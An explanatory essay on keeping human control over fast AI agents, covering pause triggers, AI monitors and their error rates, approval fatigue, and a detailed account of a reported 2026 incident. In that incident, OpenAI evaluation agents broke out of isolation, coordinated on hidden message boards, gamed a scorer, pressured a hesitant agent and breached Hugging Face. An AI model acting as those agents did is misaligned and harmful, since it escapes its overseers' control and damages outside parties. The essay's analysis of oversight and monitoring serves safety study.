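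An automatic pause needs a trigger, and a suitable one is harder to find for AI research than for trading. An exchange can watch the price, but a company running research agents would have to guess which signs would indicate trouble, such as unusual logins, unexpected spending or attempts to reach computers outside the project. If the trigger is too sensitive, it interrupts a lot of legitimate work, and staff who have dealt with repeated false alarms may dismiss the next one.

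Pausing also causes delay, which matters when there are rivals. The exchange stopped everyone who traded the contract, so no trader gained on another, but rivals can gain on an AI company that pauses alone. The pressure is worse in war. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes military systems that leave the final decision to people but cut the time for finding and striking a target from hours to minutes or even seconds. A commander who takes an hour to check each target may lose to one who does not.

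The delay is smaller if the system stops only before steps that people cannot undo. Digi.no's *Menneskelig kontroll av KI*, a Norwegian opinion piece, describes a model for governing AI agents that Singapore launched in January 2026. Under this model, people approve critical and irreversible steps, technical limits confine the agents the rest of the time, and "watchdog" agents report unusual behaviour.

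Suppose a project takes a person 200 hours of thought, or an AI system 4 hours at 50 times that speed, and includes four irreversible steps that staff must approve. If each approval takes an hour, the project takes 8 hours and the system is still 25 times as fast as a person. If staff give approvals only in the morning, the project takes most of a week. A company can therefore keep much of the speed if someone is available to respond quickly, although a rival that skips the approvals will finish in half the time.

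People also disagree about how much they should hand over. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to a report that some people at his company thought sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he rejected surrendering human free will to AI and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". This is a principle for governing a society, and it leaves open how many of an agent's daily actions a company should check.

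### Supervisors that are as fast as the system

A person can supervise fast AI agents by using another fast AI system, usually called a monitor. The monitor can read everything the agents write, compare it with what they were asked to do, and alert a person when something looks wrong. It can run continuously, and a company can run as many copies as it needs. Monitoring may also be easier than the agents' work, because noticing that an agent has left its assigned task takes less skill than doing the task. A slower or weaker model that people have tested thoroughly could therefore monitor a stronger one.

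How much this helps depends on the monitor's error rate. If 1,200 agents each take 100 actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, it raises 120 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, handling them takes 20 hours, or a day's work for two and a half people. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in a hundred, the company needs 25 people to handle the false alarms.

A second monitor can reduce the load by checking the first one's alarms, and it can also catch harmful actions that the first one missed. Two monitors that each catch 90 per cent of harmful actions will together catch 99 per cent if their mistakes are independent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may still catch only 90 per cent.

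People then have to trust the monitor. If it can stop the agents without approval, people have delegated the decision to it. If it needs a person's approval, the decision happens at human speed again and depends on how carefully that person reads the request. Warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. The Straits Times article mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

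*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. They are usually also trying to get their own work done with the agent, so they have a reason to click "yes". Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

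The other part is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over in a rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to AI agents. A programmer who has not written code for a year will find it harder to spot a subtle mistake in an agent's code, and someone who learned the job with agents may never have had that skill.

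They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If reviewers approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, even if nobody intends it.

The paper suggests many remedies:

- reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
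- the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review all at once;
- managers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training;
- reviewers take turns, and regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- nobody approves work from which they would benefit.

Several of these deliberately increase t_decide to help the reviewer make a better decision, so a company can use them only if the system waits or the harm develops slowly enough for the reviewer to prevent it. They work best when people review a few irreversible steps, and worst when people try to follow everything the system does.

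Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long series of actions while the user tries to keep up. Others hope for better explanations of what agents are doing, but tired people don't read explanations closely, and explanations can be wrong. Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, but the paper argues that nobody has yet shown such systems to be possible.

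The evidence for lost skill is weaker than the evidence for approval fatigue. It comes largely from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from people's own reports. The paper doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at supervising agents, or how much the remedies help. It is a position paper, and two of its three writers work for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into the month before.

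A good answer to the worry about trust is for people to test a monitor slowly and then let it act quickly. They can spend months feeding it recorded cases of good and bad behaviour, including planted errors, and put it in charge of an emergency stop only once it has done well. The exchange handled its five-second pause the same way. Testing in advance is much easier than judging each alarm in real time. But the recorded cases come from older systems, and a more capable system might cause kinds of trouble that nobody thought to include.

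### Slow institutions and digital harm

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to change slowly even if AI advances quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, which usually takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Fields in which mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, are especially slow to adopt AI.

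If a harmful plan has to pass through such institutions, people have plenty of time to stop it. A system that designed a dangerous product in an afternoon would still need a factory to make it, an agency to approve it and customers to buy it. Most of t_harm would be waiting, as with research that depends on physical experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people can keep control without approving every action. Engineers in other fields use monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on access.

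But some harm doesn't require a factory or an agency. A program can copy private data, delete files, move money or break into other computers at the speed of the network, without any physical step. Exchanges can cancel trades and companies can restore files from backups, but nobody can reliably take back private data that strangers have copied.

Slow institutions can also make things worse, because the people who have to respond to the harm work in them too. Slowness protects only when it delays the harm more than it delays the response. If a warning takes six weeks to reach the manager who can act on it, those six weeks count towards t_notice.

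### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

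Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the 27 June alert, and OpenAI announced the training pause separately.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
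| 27 June | A security alert leads to the message board; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which also wipes the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12–13 July | They extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
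| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its newest models |

Nine days passed between the break-in and its attribution. During that time, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. According to Willison, OpenAI realised what had happened only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

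METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises their findings for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in. The investigators examined only the week OpenAI had asked them to, so their report is not an independent check on the earlier warnings.

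The incident fails the detect-and-stop test. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later, but OpenAI didn't begin to stop them until 19 July. By then they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, as Axios reports, and had downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials but not undo the copying. The damage could have been much worse if anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that Hugging Face's users download, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of this.

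The agents didn't need great ability to get into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. They could keep trying because each failure set them back so little. Hugging Face was therefore vulnerable to their speed, even if speed is different from intelligence.

OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout. It let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and it began shutting evaluations down on the same day as the alert of Sunday 19 July. It had also chosen to test the agents without many of the safeguards it gives its customers' models. In a later evaluation, ordinary ChatGPT's safeguards reduced the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding computer systems more than 100-fold. Pauses and limits would therefore probably have worked if OpenAI had used them in time. But OpenAI might have lost the ability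 to use them, because by 19 July the agents had gained access to parts of its network, including credentials for its security monitoring.

Fast supervisors worked where someone had switched them on. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and analysed it "largely with AI of our own". OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. By OpenAI's own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved them with the benefit of hindsight. This kind of monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

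Institutions slowed the response to the attack but not the attack itself, which was wholly digital. OpenAI admits that the team leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not understand the importance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent use it in late May.

### Speed, number or poor monitoring

Poor monitoring explains most of the delay. OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in and another two weeks before it, which was plenty of time for people to respond at ordinary speed. Hugging Face noticed the same agents, running at the same speed, within about four days, while OpenAI took more than a week.

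Many agents working at once can also produce more than a person can review. In the week that METR and Redwood studied, the agents posted about 10,000 messages and files a day, or seven a minute. Someone who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than seven working weeks to read that week's output. Fortune reports that Hugging Face made a similar point about the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret. Because there were so many agents, they could also divide the work and share what they found. After one agent discovered a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours, according to Forlini.

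The agents' serial speed probably mattered least. Fortune dates the attack to 9–13 July, and 17,600 actions over those five days average about two and a half per minute across all 700 agents, or 25 per agent for the whole attack. A few busy people could have typed that many commands, though they would have had to sleep. The average also hides bursts of activity and leaves out the reasoning between actions, but it doesn't suggest that the agents were simply too fast to catch.

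Speed still had some effect. If the agents had needed ten times as long, there would have been months for the observation from late May to reach someone who understood it. The group also made decisions quickly. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but it complied after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A supervisor who wanted to support the hesitating agent would have had to step in within those six minutes.

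Monitoring would not have removed the cause either. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

OpenAI's new rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. That would have been quick enough against the agents of July 2026, with a day's warning. If similar agents worked 50 times as fast and never had to wait for anything, a day's warning would shrink to 29 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut the agents down automatically.
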